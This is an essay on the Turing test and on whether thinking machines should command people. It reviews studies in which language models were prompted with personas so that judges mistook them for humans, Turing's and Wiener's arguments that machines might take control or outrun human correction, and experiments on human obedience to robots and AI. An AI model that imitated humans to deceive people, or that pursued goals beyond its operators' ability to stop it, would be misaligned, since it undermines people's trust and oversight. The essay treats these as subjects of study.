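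The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked an average of only about five questions. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine. If judges could spot it 60% of the time, a study of this size would fail to detect that ability about three times in four.

Colloquial language misled the Finnish judges most. In 23 rounds they took it as a sign of the human, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. Probing for known weaknesses of language models worked better.

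Segersven and Henttonen also asked ChatGPT to write the instructions for its own part, which were meant to make a language model a credible imitator. It proposed a Finnish student or worker between 18 and 35, who would sometimes forget details and would avoid lists and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only that each answer should be about as long as the human's. ChatGPT 5.2 thus seems to have figured out, when asked, what it would take to appear humanlike. Bergen said in Dolan (2026), *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, that models were perhaps less able to figure this out than to appear humanlike.

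People are better at spotting machines that speak. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken dialogue and found that human judges were correct about 73% of the time.

Software can also find differences that people miss. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication*, had nine freely available language models write replies on social media, then trained a program to tell these from replies by real users. The program was right 70% to 80% of the time even after they adjusted the models to sound more human, and emotional language still distinguished the models' replies. But most of the models were small, and the program judged single replies without holding a conversation, so this doesn't contradict the results with human judges.

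By late 2026, language models with suitable instructions could pass with ordinary judges in typed conversations of up to 15 minutes, and perhaps longer. Jones and Bergen leave expert judges, rewards for correct verdicts and sessions of several hours to future work. It isn't clear how much expertise would help. In their 2023 test, people who knew more about language models were better at spotting them, but in the later study this knowledge made no consistent difference. These results also fall well short of passing a test with no questions barred, which Turing thought in 1952 was at least a century away.

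### The gaming problem

How strongly a pass supports the claim that a machine understands depends on how often machines that understand nothing would also pass. Almost everyone agrees that ELIZA understands nothing, so the 23% of judges it fooled in five minutes gives a first estimate. If a machine that understood would fool half the judges, fooling a single judge would raise an initial 10% probability of understanding to about 19%. GPT-4.5 fooled 185 of 254 judges, which ELIZA would almost never do, but this shows only that GPT-4.5 is much better at the test than ELIZA. To know how strongly its pass supports understanding, we need to know how often a language model that had learned from human writing but understood nothing would pass, and nobody has that figure.

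A language model might well pass the Turing test often. People write constantly about grief, toothache and changing their minds, and a model that predicts their writing well will produce the same words, whether or not it feels or understands anything.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem, though nobody has to intend any deception. They raised it about sentience, the capacity to feel. Researchers look for signs of sentience in animals, such as tending a wound. A crab that tends its wound can't have picked up the habit from descriptions of pain, but a language model is trained on text full of them. The model can reproduce the signs for that reason alone, so in its case they are no longer good evidence of sentience.

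One of the Finnish judges asked the two players, a human and a machine, what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. Both gave sensible advice, although the machine had never been a child.

Machines can produce signs of belief just as easily. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) had a language model impersonate more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science and respond to 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist." The model's answers differed from the real people's by only a few per cent on average. Because the same model could answer as people who disagree with one another, its agreement with a statement is poor evidence of what it believes, if it believes anything.

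The persona in the three-player study raises a similar doubt. It raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%, but a few lines about slang can hardly have given the model an understanding it had lacked before. Jones and Bergen defend the pass by arguing that every program needs some instructions, and that without any a language model would lose by admitting to being an AI. This is a good defence of the claim that these models pass the test, but it doesn't make passing better evidence of thought, because something other than thought evidently decided whether the model won.

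None of this shows that language models lack minds. An applicant who has seen the interviewer's marking guide may still be the best person for the job, but his good answers no longer help the interviewer tell whether he is.

The gaming problem most weakens evidence of consciousness, because a language model can easily report pain whether or not it feels any. It least weakens evidence of problem-solving, because a machine that produces the solution to a new problem has solved it. Evidence of understanding falls in between. A model can copy a stock phrase about Christmas, but it is harder to copy an apt answer to an odd question that nobody has asked before, like the ones in Turing's examination about the sonnet. The judges in these studies rarely asked such questions.

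### Arguments that present systems think

Jones and Bergen don't claim that their results prove intelligence, but they argue that superficial tricks alone can't explain them. To reach 50%, a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it plays against. They are right that tricks aren't enough, as ELIZA's failures show. A model has to give sensible replies to whatever the judge says just to stay level with the human. But once both players do that, a missing comma or a bit of slang may decide the verdict, so tricks could still account for much of GPT-4.5's lead.

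Segersven and Henttonen reasonably think that people who dismiss passing as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence a fluent conversation takes. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera observe that language models seem to be the talking machine that Descartes found inconceivable. The models plainly don't have a separate part for every remark, and Shieber's calculation rules out a complete table of stored conversations, so they must have some general method for producing replies. Searle asked whether a general method for predicting what people would say amounts to understanding what they say, and better replies alone won't settle that question.

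People who argue that machines already think usually rely on more than conversation. In the journal *Nature* in 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued that language models already have general intelligence, by which they mean sufficient competence across a wide range of subjects. They don't require a mind that works like ours, or perfection, since no human is good at everything. They say that we credit other people with general intelligence because of what they can do, and that we should judge machines by the same standard. Language models can converse, write programs and solve difficult mathematical problems.

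One reply is that models may do well on standard tests because they have memorised similar material or found shortcuts, a worry among researchers that Jones and Bergen note. This is a serious objection to a score on a published exam, but much less serious when a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before. Critics can also point to simple mistakes that models make and no competent person would. Chen and his colleagues can answer that people make strange mistakes too, as optical illusions show.

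A better reply is that they have shown less than the word "intelligence" suggests. If thinking means solving problems across many subjects, their case is strong, and it doesn't need the Turing test. But their case gives someone who accepts Searle's argument little reason to change his mind about whether machines understand, and it doesn't settle whether machines are conscious.

### Why passing did not end the argument

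Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. People now casually say that a chatbot is thinking, but anyone who means more than that it is working on a problem can still expect to be contradicted.

This is partly because machines gained abilities in an order Turing didn't foresee. His interrogator asks for sums, chess moves and verse, which must have seemed hard for a machine in 1950. Computers mastered arithmetic and chess long before they could hold a conversation, so people stopped treating those skills as distinctively human. In the three-player study, judges were more often right when they took a witness's ignorance as a sign of humanity. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. If a machine wins by hiding how much it knows, its win doesn't clearly show intelligence.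 Bergen told Dolan that the test is increasingly measuring "humanlikeness".

The researchers also disagree about what the test is for. Jones and Bergen would count it as one of several kinds of evidence about intelligence. Segersven and Henttonen use it to find out whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. They cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

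Winchell (2025), in *Can machines think efficiently?*, accepts that machines have passed the Turing test and proposes a new one in which the interrogator also sees how much energy each player spends on an answer. This might well help to tell a machine from a person, but it is less clear what energy use has to do with thinking, since something can waste energy and still think.

Some of the critics are probably changing the test unfairly, but it can be fair to change a test after someone passes it. A bank that discovers an excellent forgery will redesign its notes without first accepting the forgery as money. Critics who rely on the gaming problem, unlike those convinced by Searle, can similarly name evidence that would be harder to copy, such as signs of feeling in a machine whose training text never mentioned feelings.

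## Assuming that machines think instead of proving it

Better evidence about whether machines think may take a long time to arrive, and some people will never accept any. Meanwhile, companies and armies have to decide whether a machine may direct their people. They could avoid the delay by assuming that the machine thinks and asking whether it should be in charge even then. Turing took a similar approach in 1951.

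### Turing on machines taking control

Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, quotes the climax of Turing's talk "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". Turing asks his listeners to assume "for the sake of argument" that intelligent machines are a genuine possibility, and to consider the consequences of building them. He expects intellectuals to object for fear of losing their jobs, but thinks they would probably be mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

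1. Once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip our "feeble powers".
2. They wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

So at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's novel of 1872.

Turing assumes only that intelligent machines are possible and that somebody builds them. His argument then depends on the machines learning quickly, lasting indefinitely and talking to each other. They could do all this without feeling anything, so the argument requires much less than thinking in every sense of the word.

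Turing's argument also needs the unstated premise that superior wits lead to control, but clever people often work for less clever ones. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that frightening stories about AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, natural selection produced the drive to dominate in one species of primate, and intelligent systems needn't have it. Turing could have replied that people might hand control to machines that make better decisions, whether or not the machines want it, but he doesn't in this passage. Taking control is also broader than machine command, since a machine that ran every power station would control a great deal without giving anyone an order.

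Turing made a similar conditional argument in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk from May 1951. If a machine can think, he said, it might think more intelligently than we do, and "then where should we be?" He said we might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but we would still feel humbled as a species. He thought that if this danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

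In the 1950 paper, by contrast, Turing discusses the "Heads in the Sand" objection, that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't. He says we like to think that man is superior to the rest of creation, and ideally that he must be, since then he is in no danger of losing his "commanding position". The phrase refers to our place above other creatures, not to giving orders. Turing didn't think the objection deserved a refutation and suggested consolation instead. He was right that a dreadful consequence is no evidence that machines can't think. But the fear may still be justified, and a year later he told listeners to expect much the same outcome.

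It isn't obvious how seriously Turing meant these remarks. Gonçalves reads them as satire with a serious purpose, aimed at intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power. This would explain jokes such as Turing's comparison with the danger of being overtaken by the pig or the rat. On Gonçalves's reading, Turing hoped that machines taught by individuals, rather than by large corporations or states, would help distribute power more widely. Gonçalves also cites the historian Jon Agar, who thought that Turing blurred the line between "order givers and order followers". Whether Turing was writing satire or making a forecast makes little difference to the logic, since he could assume that machines think in either case.

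Turing never explained why someone worried about machines in control may simply assume that they think. Few writers seem to have defended this assumption as a method, although several have made it or a similar one. There are at least three ways to defend it, and they prove different things.

### Granting that the machine thinks

A tenant's lawyer may argue that even if her client broke the window, the landlord sued too late. She can assume that he broke it without admitting it, because her defence works either way, and the court doesn't have to find out whether he did. Someone who objects to machine command can similarly assume that machines think and still make the objection.

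1. Suppose that the machine thinks.
2. Even so, there is a good objection to letting it command people.

So the fact that a machine thinks would not be enough to justify its command.

If premise 2 is true, nobody needs the Turing test to decide whether the objection is good, because even a perfect test could show only that machines think, which the objector has already granted.

This argument applies only to machines that think. To conclude that unthinking machines shouldn't command people either, we would have to assume that thinking never makes a machine less fit to command, which is doubtful. A thinking machine, unlike a traffic light, might have plans of its own and give orders that serve them, as a shop assistant might send customers to his brother's shop. So someone could consistently accept orders from a simple dispatch program and refuse them from a machine with its own plans.

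An objection that fails once we assume machines think may still be a good one, because it may fail only by denying what we have assumed. Similarly, a tenant's lawyer who argues that the landlord sued too late can set aside the question of who broke the window, but would have to return to it if the suit turned out to be on time.

### Reaching the same answer either way

A more ambitious argument considers both possibilities.

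1. If the machine thinks, the worker should do what it says.
2. If the machine doesn't think, she should do what it says.
3. Either it thinks or it doesn't.

So she should do what it says.

The same form works for refusing an instruction, or for any other decision, as long as both possibilities lead to it.

The warehouse is a fairly easy case. The worker should go to shelf 3 because her employer has told her to follow the scanner, and that reason holds whether or not the dispatch program thinks.

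"Thinking" can mean solving problems, understanding, being conscious or mattering morally, and a machine might do any of these without the others. That gives sixteen combinations, though some may be impossible. In the warehouse, the reason for going to shelf 3 is the employer's instruction, which doesn't depend on the program's mind. Where such a reason is available and nothing about the machine's mind outweighs it, the same argument covers every combination, so there is no need to check each one separately.

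Even then, it settles only one decision. Suppose the company wants to delete the program at the end of the year. Deleting it might wrong it if it matters morally, but otherwise the company can delete it freely. The company's decision therefore depends on whether the program matters morally, so the company can't set that question aside, although the worker still can when she wants to know which shelf to go to.

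This form of argument also can't settle whether the scanner's message is an order at all. If an order requires someone or something to mean it, the answer may well depend on what is going on inside the machine or who is behind it.

### Asking about abilities instead

Someone could also stop asking whether the machine thinks and ask whether it can do the job.

1. Whether a machine should have a task depends on whether it has certain abilities.
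2. People can test for those abilities without deciding whether it thinks.

So people can decide whether to give it the task without deciding whether it thinks.

Turing made a similar argument when he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, except that his game tested one very general ability. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, most AI researchers likewise care only whether a program works.

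For the battlefield program, the list of abilities might include telling a wounded soldier from a resting one, noticing when its map is out of date, and stopping at once when an officer overrules it. The army could test all of these in exercises, but it would need a lot of them. A program that makes a fatal mistake in one out of every 100 exercises, on average, still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without one. Ruling out a rate of one fatal mistake in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 faultless exercises, and even those would not show how the program behaves in battle.

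A critic may say that understanding belongs on the list. The natural response is to ask what a program would do wrong without it. If the critic can name a mistake, such as sending the squad towards people who are trying to surrender, the army can test for it. If he can't, it is hard to see why the squad should care whether the program understands. But he might reasonably say that the mistakes would come in situations nobody had thought of, when a commander most needs to understand what is happening. Tests can reduce that worry but not remove it, because their designers can't include situations they haven't thought of.

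The more basic difficulty is with premise 1. Somebody's ability is a good reason to take their advice, but it doesn't give them the right to issue orders. So this argument can show at most that a machine's instructions are likely to be good, not that anyone has a duty to follow them.

### Four objections with thought granted

How much it helps to assume that machines think depends on why someone objects to machine command. People might object that machines make mistakes, that nobody can be blamed when they do, that nobody consented to take orders from them, or that a machine cannot mean the orders it gives. The table shows how far each objection still holds if we grant only that the machine is good at solving problems, and if we also grant that it understands and is conscious.

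| Objection | Granting skill at solving problems | Granting understanding and consciousness as well |
|---|---|---|
| It makes mistakes | Survives | Survives |
| Nobody can be blamed | Survives | In doubt |
| Nobody consented | Survives | Survives |
| Nothing is there that could mean an order | Survives | Fails, if the machine also has a will |

Human officers think in every sense of the word and still make terrible mistakes, so assuming that a machine thinks doesn't answer the objection that it might make them too. The assumption does suggest comparing the machine with whoever would otherwise give the orders. If a program sent the squad the wrong way in 2 exercises out of 100 and the officer did so in 5, a soldier worried only about mistakes should prefer the program, even without knowing whether it thinks.

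Consent depends on the people who receive the orders, whether or not whoever or whatever gives them can think. A manager's ability to think doesn't mean that strangers in the street have agreed to work for him. If the warehouse worker has agreed to follow the scanner, her agreement still holds even though the scanner has no mind.

The objection about blame is harder to classify. It might make sense to blame a machine that understood what it was doing, or the machine might be more like a small child, who understands and feels a good deal but isn't responsible for much. Blaming the machine also may not satisfy a soldier's widow who wants compensation if the machine owns nothing.

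The last objection depends most on the machine's mind. If nothing in the machine understands the word "advance", one can argue that the machine hasn't ordered anyone to do anything. That argument no longer works if we assume the machine understands, but Hobbes's definition of command also requires a will, which a machine might lack even if it thought in all four senses. Someone who assumes that a machine thinks should therefore say whether they also assume it has a will.

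Objections to machine command based on mistakes or the lack of consent apply whether or not the machine thinks, so people who raise them can ignore the Turing test. Whether it thinks does matter to someone who objects that there is no mind behind an order to mean it. If thinking includes meaning what one says, telling him to assume that the machine thinks amounts to asking him to give up his objection without an argument.

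### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. Many people concluded from this belief that a machine's makers could always step in and correct it. Wiener thought we could probably understand any machine's behaviour eventually, but that this might happen much too late, just as a driver may hit a wall before he can react and stop the car.

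Turning off a machine's power at strategic moments, as Turing suggested, works only if somebody can recognise those moments. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he can't stand up because he gets no information from them about his body's position. In the same way, the people in charge of a fast machine may be able to stop it but lack the information they need to do so in time.

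Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, he has enough unsaleable bottles to bankrupt him. A more alarming example is a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Its builders would have to train it on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country. The battlefield program has the same problem, because the value of its record depends on the quality of the exercises that produced it.

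None of these dangers requires the machine to think in any sense beyond solving problems. Wiener says that machines can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping about him with the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". The headline emphasizes thinking, while much of Wiener's paper is about speed and badly chosen goals.

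Wiener had another argument that does depend on intelligence. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but he thought that complete intelligence and complete obedience couldn't go together. He imagined a clever Greek philosopher, owned by a less intelligent Roman, who must often have dominated his master. He feared that machines, as they came to operate at a higher level, would dominate people in the same way. The example is a guess about ancient households. It also assumes that the slave has wishes of his own, which is where Wiener's critic disagreed.

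Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. Wiener had used such programs as an example of machines escaping their makers' full control, since after 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat their programmers. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel says that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He says that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who disagrees, he says, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

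Samuel's reply doesn't answer the warning about speed. The bottle factory has no will, and its owner goes bankrupt because it does exactly what he told it to do. A machine may be too fast to correct whether or not it has a will, so in either case its owner should choose its goal carefully and keep some means of noticing when it is going wrong.

If Samuel is right, a machine can't have wishes that conflict with its owner's, so the enslaved philosopher in the Roman household is a misleading model. But Samuel stretches the word "intentions" when he traces everything a machine does back to its programmer. In his BBC talk of May 1951, Turing agreed that a machine does only what we order it to do, but pointed out that we needn't know what our orders will lead to. People can plant a seed without understanding how it grows. The factory owner's instructions led to his ruin, though he had intended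 only to make bottles.

Turing also took more seriously than Samuel the possibility that our feeling of free will is an illusion, which Samuel seems to have found absurd. Turing said that we might instead really have free will without our behaviour showing it, and that he didn't know how anyone could decide. If the feeling is an illusion, a machine's lack of free will doesn't distinguish it from a human commander.

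Samuel (1981) still rejected Wiener's fears two decades later. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, he called Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and thought events had largely shown the fears to be unjustified. But he approved of what Wiener had written in 1952, that the dangers of machines didn't come from an independent will and were only our own "stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. Unsaleable bottles are a fair example of such a shortcoming, so Wiener could have kept most of his 1960 warning without retracting that claim.

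Something without a will can also be a master in a looser sense. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey hoped that machinery would become a means of life and no longer its despotic master. He was writing about industry and mass communication before electronic computers existed, so people worried about mastery by machines long before any machine might plausibly think. But Dewey's master gives no orders. His remark is about how people's lives come to depend on their instruments, and it doesn't show that an instrument can command anyone.

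### Moral standing and the people behind the machine

One objection to assuming that machines think is that it may lead people to assume that machines have moral standing too. Because the word "thinks" stays the same, someone can easily grant that a machine thinks, meaning that it solves problems, and later argue as if she had granted that people can wrong it.

Early writers on machines discussed the two subjects together. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) describes the proceedings of a New York University philosophy institute, published in 1960, in which Wiener said that more complex programming raised questions of a "quasi-moral and a quasi-human nature". In the same volume, the philosopher Hilary Putnam briefly discussed whether machines might have souls. Watanabe, another contributor, thought that a machine made of protein might be conscious, but that nobody could expect consciousness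 from one made of vacuum tubes and transistors. On this view, an electronic machine could solve problems without feeling anything.

Wiener's paper in *Science* compares machines with slaves without suggesting that machines suffer. He grants that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but says that he is concerned with a different fault, the contradiction in wanting a slave who is both intelligent and subservient. The "quasi-moral problems" he mentions are those that arise when fast machines and slow people work together, not questions about people's duties to machines.

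The best reply to the objection is to state exactly what one is assuming and not to treat it later as proven. If a tenant's lawyer assumes for the sake of argument that her client broke a window, she hasn't admitted that he did, and the landlord can't use her argument to bill him for the repair. Likewise, someone who argues that a machine shouldn't command people even if it thinks has not admitted that it thinks, much less that switching it off would be wrong.

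That reply works when the conclusion is about what the machine may do to people, but not when it is about what people may do to the machine. Suppose an army lets a program command a squad on the condition that an officer can cut its power at any time. If the program matters morally, cutting the power might harm it, and the officer would need to weigh that harm against the danger to the soldiers. In most emergencies the soldiers' lives would presumably matter more. But the army can't show this by assuming that the program thinks and leaving open whether it matters morally. It has to address that question or give a reason for cutting the power that is strong enough in either case.

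The other objection is that the assumption may hide the people behind the machine. In the 1950 paper, Turing explains stored instructions with a mother who wants Tommy to stop at the cobbler's every morning to see if her shoes are ready. She could ask him each day, or put up a notice in the hall that he will see when he leaves for school. When Tommy reads the notice and goes to the cobbler's, he is obeying his mother. If we assumed that the notice thinks, we might discuss whether it has the right to give Tommy orders and forget to ask whether his mother does.

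Samuel similarly complained that people who followed Wiener were blaming the computer for human failings. The introduction to Pinker's essay quotes Wiener himself as saying that the danger comes "from what man makes of" the machine. In the warehouse, assuming that the scanner thinks could easily distract from the company that sets the worker's rate.

But everyone accepts that a foreman thinks, and we can still hold his company responsible for the orders he gives at work. It is a mistake to suppose that when a machine makes decisions, nobody else does. Whenever we assume that a machine thinks, we can avoid this mistake by asking who chose it, who can change its instructions and who can stop it. In the warehouse, the answers are managers and software suppliers, whether or not the program thinks.

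They may be less reassuring on the battlefield. We can easily name the officer who put the program in charge and hold that officer responsible for using it. But if Wiener was right about speed, the program may have given the order that killed the officer's soldiers before the officer or anyone else could stop it.

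## What makes people follow a machine's instructions

In most experiments, many people do what a machine tells them, sometimes to their own disadvantage. De facto command requires only that people obey, so machines can have it before anyone settles whether they think. It is therefore of practical use to assume that a machine thinks and ask whether it should command people.

### Renaming files for a robot

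*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment at the University of Manitoba that tested whether people would obey a robot when they wanted to stop. The researchers asked participants to change file extensions from .jpg to .png for 80 minutes, supposedly to produce data for a computer system. They told each participant three times that they could leave at any time. When someone tried to, the experimenter urged them on increasingly firmly, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue."

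In an experiment where people were told to rename files, half of the participants had a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat as their experimenter, and the others had a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), by two of the researchers, reports that 86% of the people with the actor continued to the end, compared with 46% of those with the robot. People argued with the robot and offered it compromises. Some said afterwards that it might have been broken, but they had kept renaming files anyway.

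According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, someone in the next room controlled the robot's speech and gestures. The robot understood nothing, so people can't have obeyed it on account of any mind it had. They may have obeyed because they thought it had one, since the researchers had described it as "highly advanced in artificial intelligence".

The percentages would fit 12 of 14 people obeying the actor and 6 of 13 obeying the robot. If the groups were that small, the true rate of obedience to the robot could easily be anywhere from 20% to 75%.

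In later experiments at Manitoba, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (*Please continue, we need more data*, 2016) again found that about half of the participants kept obeying a robot after saying they wanted to stop. They found no effect of the robot's body or how autonomous it seemed, and they suggest that whether people see the robot as having authority matters more. If people obey a robot equally whether or not it seems to act for itself, their obedience probably doesn't depend much on what they think of its mind, although the experiments may have missed an effect.

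Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, repeated the task in Poland with a humanoid robot called Pepper. This time 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a person. People also did less work for the robot, renaming 224 files on average compared with 355 for the person, according to SWPS University, where the researchers are based. The average time per file was 82 seconds under the robot and 23 under the person. That gap is much larger than the drop in files would suggest, so a few very slow participants probably account for part of it. Some people evidently obeyed the robot by staying at the desk but didn't work very hard.

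A robot in charge can also be less persuasive. University of Toronto Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes an experiment in which the robot Pepper helped 32 volunteers with tasks such as memorising sequences. Pepper also ran the experiment for some volunteers, while a person ran it for the others. People took Pepper's suggestions more readily when it only helped. NeuroLogica Blog's *Will We Respect a Robot's Authority?* (2021), which seems to discuss the same experiment, mentions the researchers' guess that people didn't quite accept a robot as a legitimate authority. This is compatible with the file-renaming results, because the Toronto experiment measured how people took advice, and people may well obey a supervisor whose advice they distrust.

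### Orders to give electric shocks

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants to give stronger and stronger electric shocks to a man behind a wall whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. In some versions, about two-thirds continued to 450 volts. Researchers who repeat the experiment today stop at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts, for ethical reasons.

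Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports on a version with a robot as the experimenter. Twenty people took orders from the robot and 20 from a professor, and 18 in each group (90%) pressed all ten switches. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, found the same rate with a human experimenter and 40 participants.

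The robot seems to have been about as effective as the professor, but the groups were too small to establish this. When 18 out of 20 people obey, the true rate could be from about 68% to 99%. Nearly everyone obeys up to 150 volts anyway, so the shortened experiment may miss a difference that would have appeared at higher voltages.

Psychologists disagree about why people obey in these experiments. Milgram thought that people enter an "agentic state", carrying out an authority's orders without feeling fully responsible for what they do. Another theory is that people obey because they dread a clash with the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis in which about 11% of participants completed the experiment when they could stop without starting a clash, compared with about 55% when they couldn't. People who obey a robot for this reason must be reacting to it as something they could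 offend. The participants in Manitoba who argued with their robot seem to have reacted this way. But people can do so without believing that a robot has feelings, just as they may apologise to a chair they have bumped into.

A third theory is that participants identify with science and want to help the experimenter. If so, the robot might only be passing on the experimenter's wishes. Grzyb and Dolinski doubt this theory because people in another experiment obeyed just as often when they thought it was a marketing test.

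They also note that Milgram's more polite prompts usually worked, but the last one, a plain order, always led people to refuse. It told them they had no choice, although the experimenter had promised that they could leave. So a machine may get more obedience if its manner isn't imperious.

Science in Poland also reports that, in research on evacuating a burning building, most people followed a robot even when it picked a dark room with no visible exit as the escape route. The report doesn't give the number of participants. Following a guide out of a fire is also closer to taking advice than to obeying an order, because people in a fire already want to get out and may suppose the robot knows a way they can't see.

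### A rule from ChatGPT

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which used no robot. The 977 participants, Americans recruited online, each saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents apiece. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button and kept the rest. The rule was not to press it until a minus sign on the screen changed to a plus. This took 12 seconds, so following the rule cost $1.20 out of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

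The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and told the others that another user of the recruitment website had chosen it. In the first group 64.3% followed the rule, and in the second 63.9% did. If the groups were about equal in size, the true difference is unlikely to be more than seven percentage points.

The rule to wait came without a reason, so it was closer to a command in Hobbes's sense than to advice. Participants were more likely to follow it if they thought others would follow it or disapprove of breaking it, and these beliefs hardly depended on who had made the rule. People may therefore follow a machine's rule partly because of what they expect from one another, which doesn't require the machine to have a mind.

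But neither ChatGPT nor the stranger had any power over the participants. Perhaps people tend to follow rules in experiments no matter who they are told wrote them. In two earlier coin experiments, about 58% followed the rule.

Other experiments have made AI the manager. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people did repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI or a combination of the two. The AI gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but this didn't harm workers' motivation or their sense of fairness. The researchers attribute this to a weaker emotional reaction to the AI's ratings, and warn that it could make exploitation easier. If they are right, people may put up with more from a machine because they don't take its judgements personally.

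However, *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, describes five studies in which people reported lower status and more negative emotions under algorithmic management. Some participants took instructions from a manager based on GPT-3, an early language model. The review also describes an experiment with online workers that found no significant difference between human and AI managers in performance, motivation or perceived fairness. In a survey for the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. People's opinions about working for a machine are therefore a poor guide to whether they will do it.

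### Obeying the machine or the people behind it

A university had put the Nao robot in charge of the file-renaming experiment, so the participants may have been obeying the university. The Manitoba researchers suggest that people may shift the authority from the robot to a person. To test this, a professor could tell participants to stop while the robot tells them to continue. If they stopped, the robot's authority would seem to have come from the professor.

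If people obey a machine because of the institution behind it, that affects whose command it is more than whether they obey. Soldiers obey a lieutenant largely because of the army behind him, and few would follow his orders if the army disowned him. He still has de facto command as long as they obey. A machine backed by a company or an army could have de facto command in the same way.

Few of these studies measured what participants believed about the machines' minds. Suri and colleagues asked how close participants felt to the source of the rule. Those who felt closer adjusted their behaviour more to what they thought others did and expected, whether the rule came from ChatGPT or a person. But someone can feel close to ChatGPT, perhaps from using it every day, without believing that it thinks.

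Beliefs about a machine's mind may well affect how many people obey it. Some participants may have obeyed because they had privately decided that the machine was thinking. Others might be less willing to carry out a cruel instruction if they thought that nothing behind it could understand cruelty. The experiments support only the claim that people can obey machines even though nobody has settled whether those machines think.

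### Trusting a system that is usually right

People may also follow a machine because they trust it more than their own judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system that has usually been right, despite good evidence that it is wrong this time.

*Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025) describes how staff at American airports relied on the government's list of terrorism suspects. They stopped James Robinson, an airline pilot, from boarding his own plane because his name was on the list, although he was certified to carry a gun in the cockpit. Air marshals whose names resembled those of suspects couldn't board the flights they were supposed to protect. In Florida, an 18-month-old girl had to leave a plane. Some security staff admitted they had acted against their own judgement.

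A system like this can have an excellent record and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one passenger in a million is a real suspect, and the system flags that suspect along with one in every 10,000 innocent passengers. Out of a million passengers, it flags the suspect and about 100 innocent people. It classifies about 99.99% of passengers correctly, but about 100 of its 101 alarms are false. Staff who trust the alarms because of the overall record will usually stop the wrong person.

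These cases don't prove that the staff trusted the system. A clerk who lets a flagged passenger board could lose her job if he turns out to be dangerous, but she risks much less by delaying a toddler. She might be sure the computer is wrong and still follow its instructions. The participants in Manitoba who kept working for a robot they thought was broken can't have obeyed because they considered it reliable, either.

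Suri and colleagues describe an experiment that measured trust in a machine. Participants sent ChatGPT an average of 54% of their money in a game that depends on the other player's willingness to return some of it. They still sent 41% after learning that it had instructions to act selfishly. A clear warning therefore removed only part of their trust, though this isn't quite automation bias, since the participants had no long record of ChatGPT's play to rely on.

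### Scanners and apps

People have more to lose by ignoring a machine at work than in a laboratory. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' experiences with AI in different roles, found that AI systems that assign work make compliance the default and leave workers worse off if they deviate. Workers said others assumed the system's output was correct. Managers worried that ignoring it would disrupt everyone else's work, while lower-ranking workers often felt they were taking direction from a system they had little part in shaping.

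The study also found that when AI replaced a human supervisor, workers had fewer reasons and chances to ask questions, negotiate exceptions and learn from the answers. If a warehouse worker's scanner displays an instruction to lift something too heavy for her, she may have nobody nearby to discuss it with.

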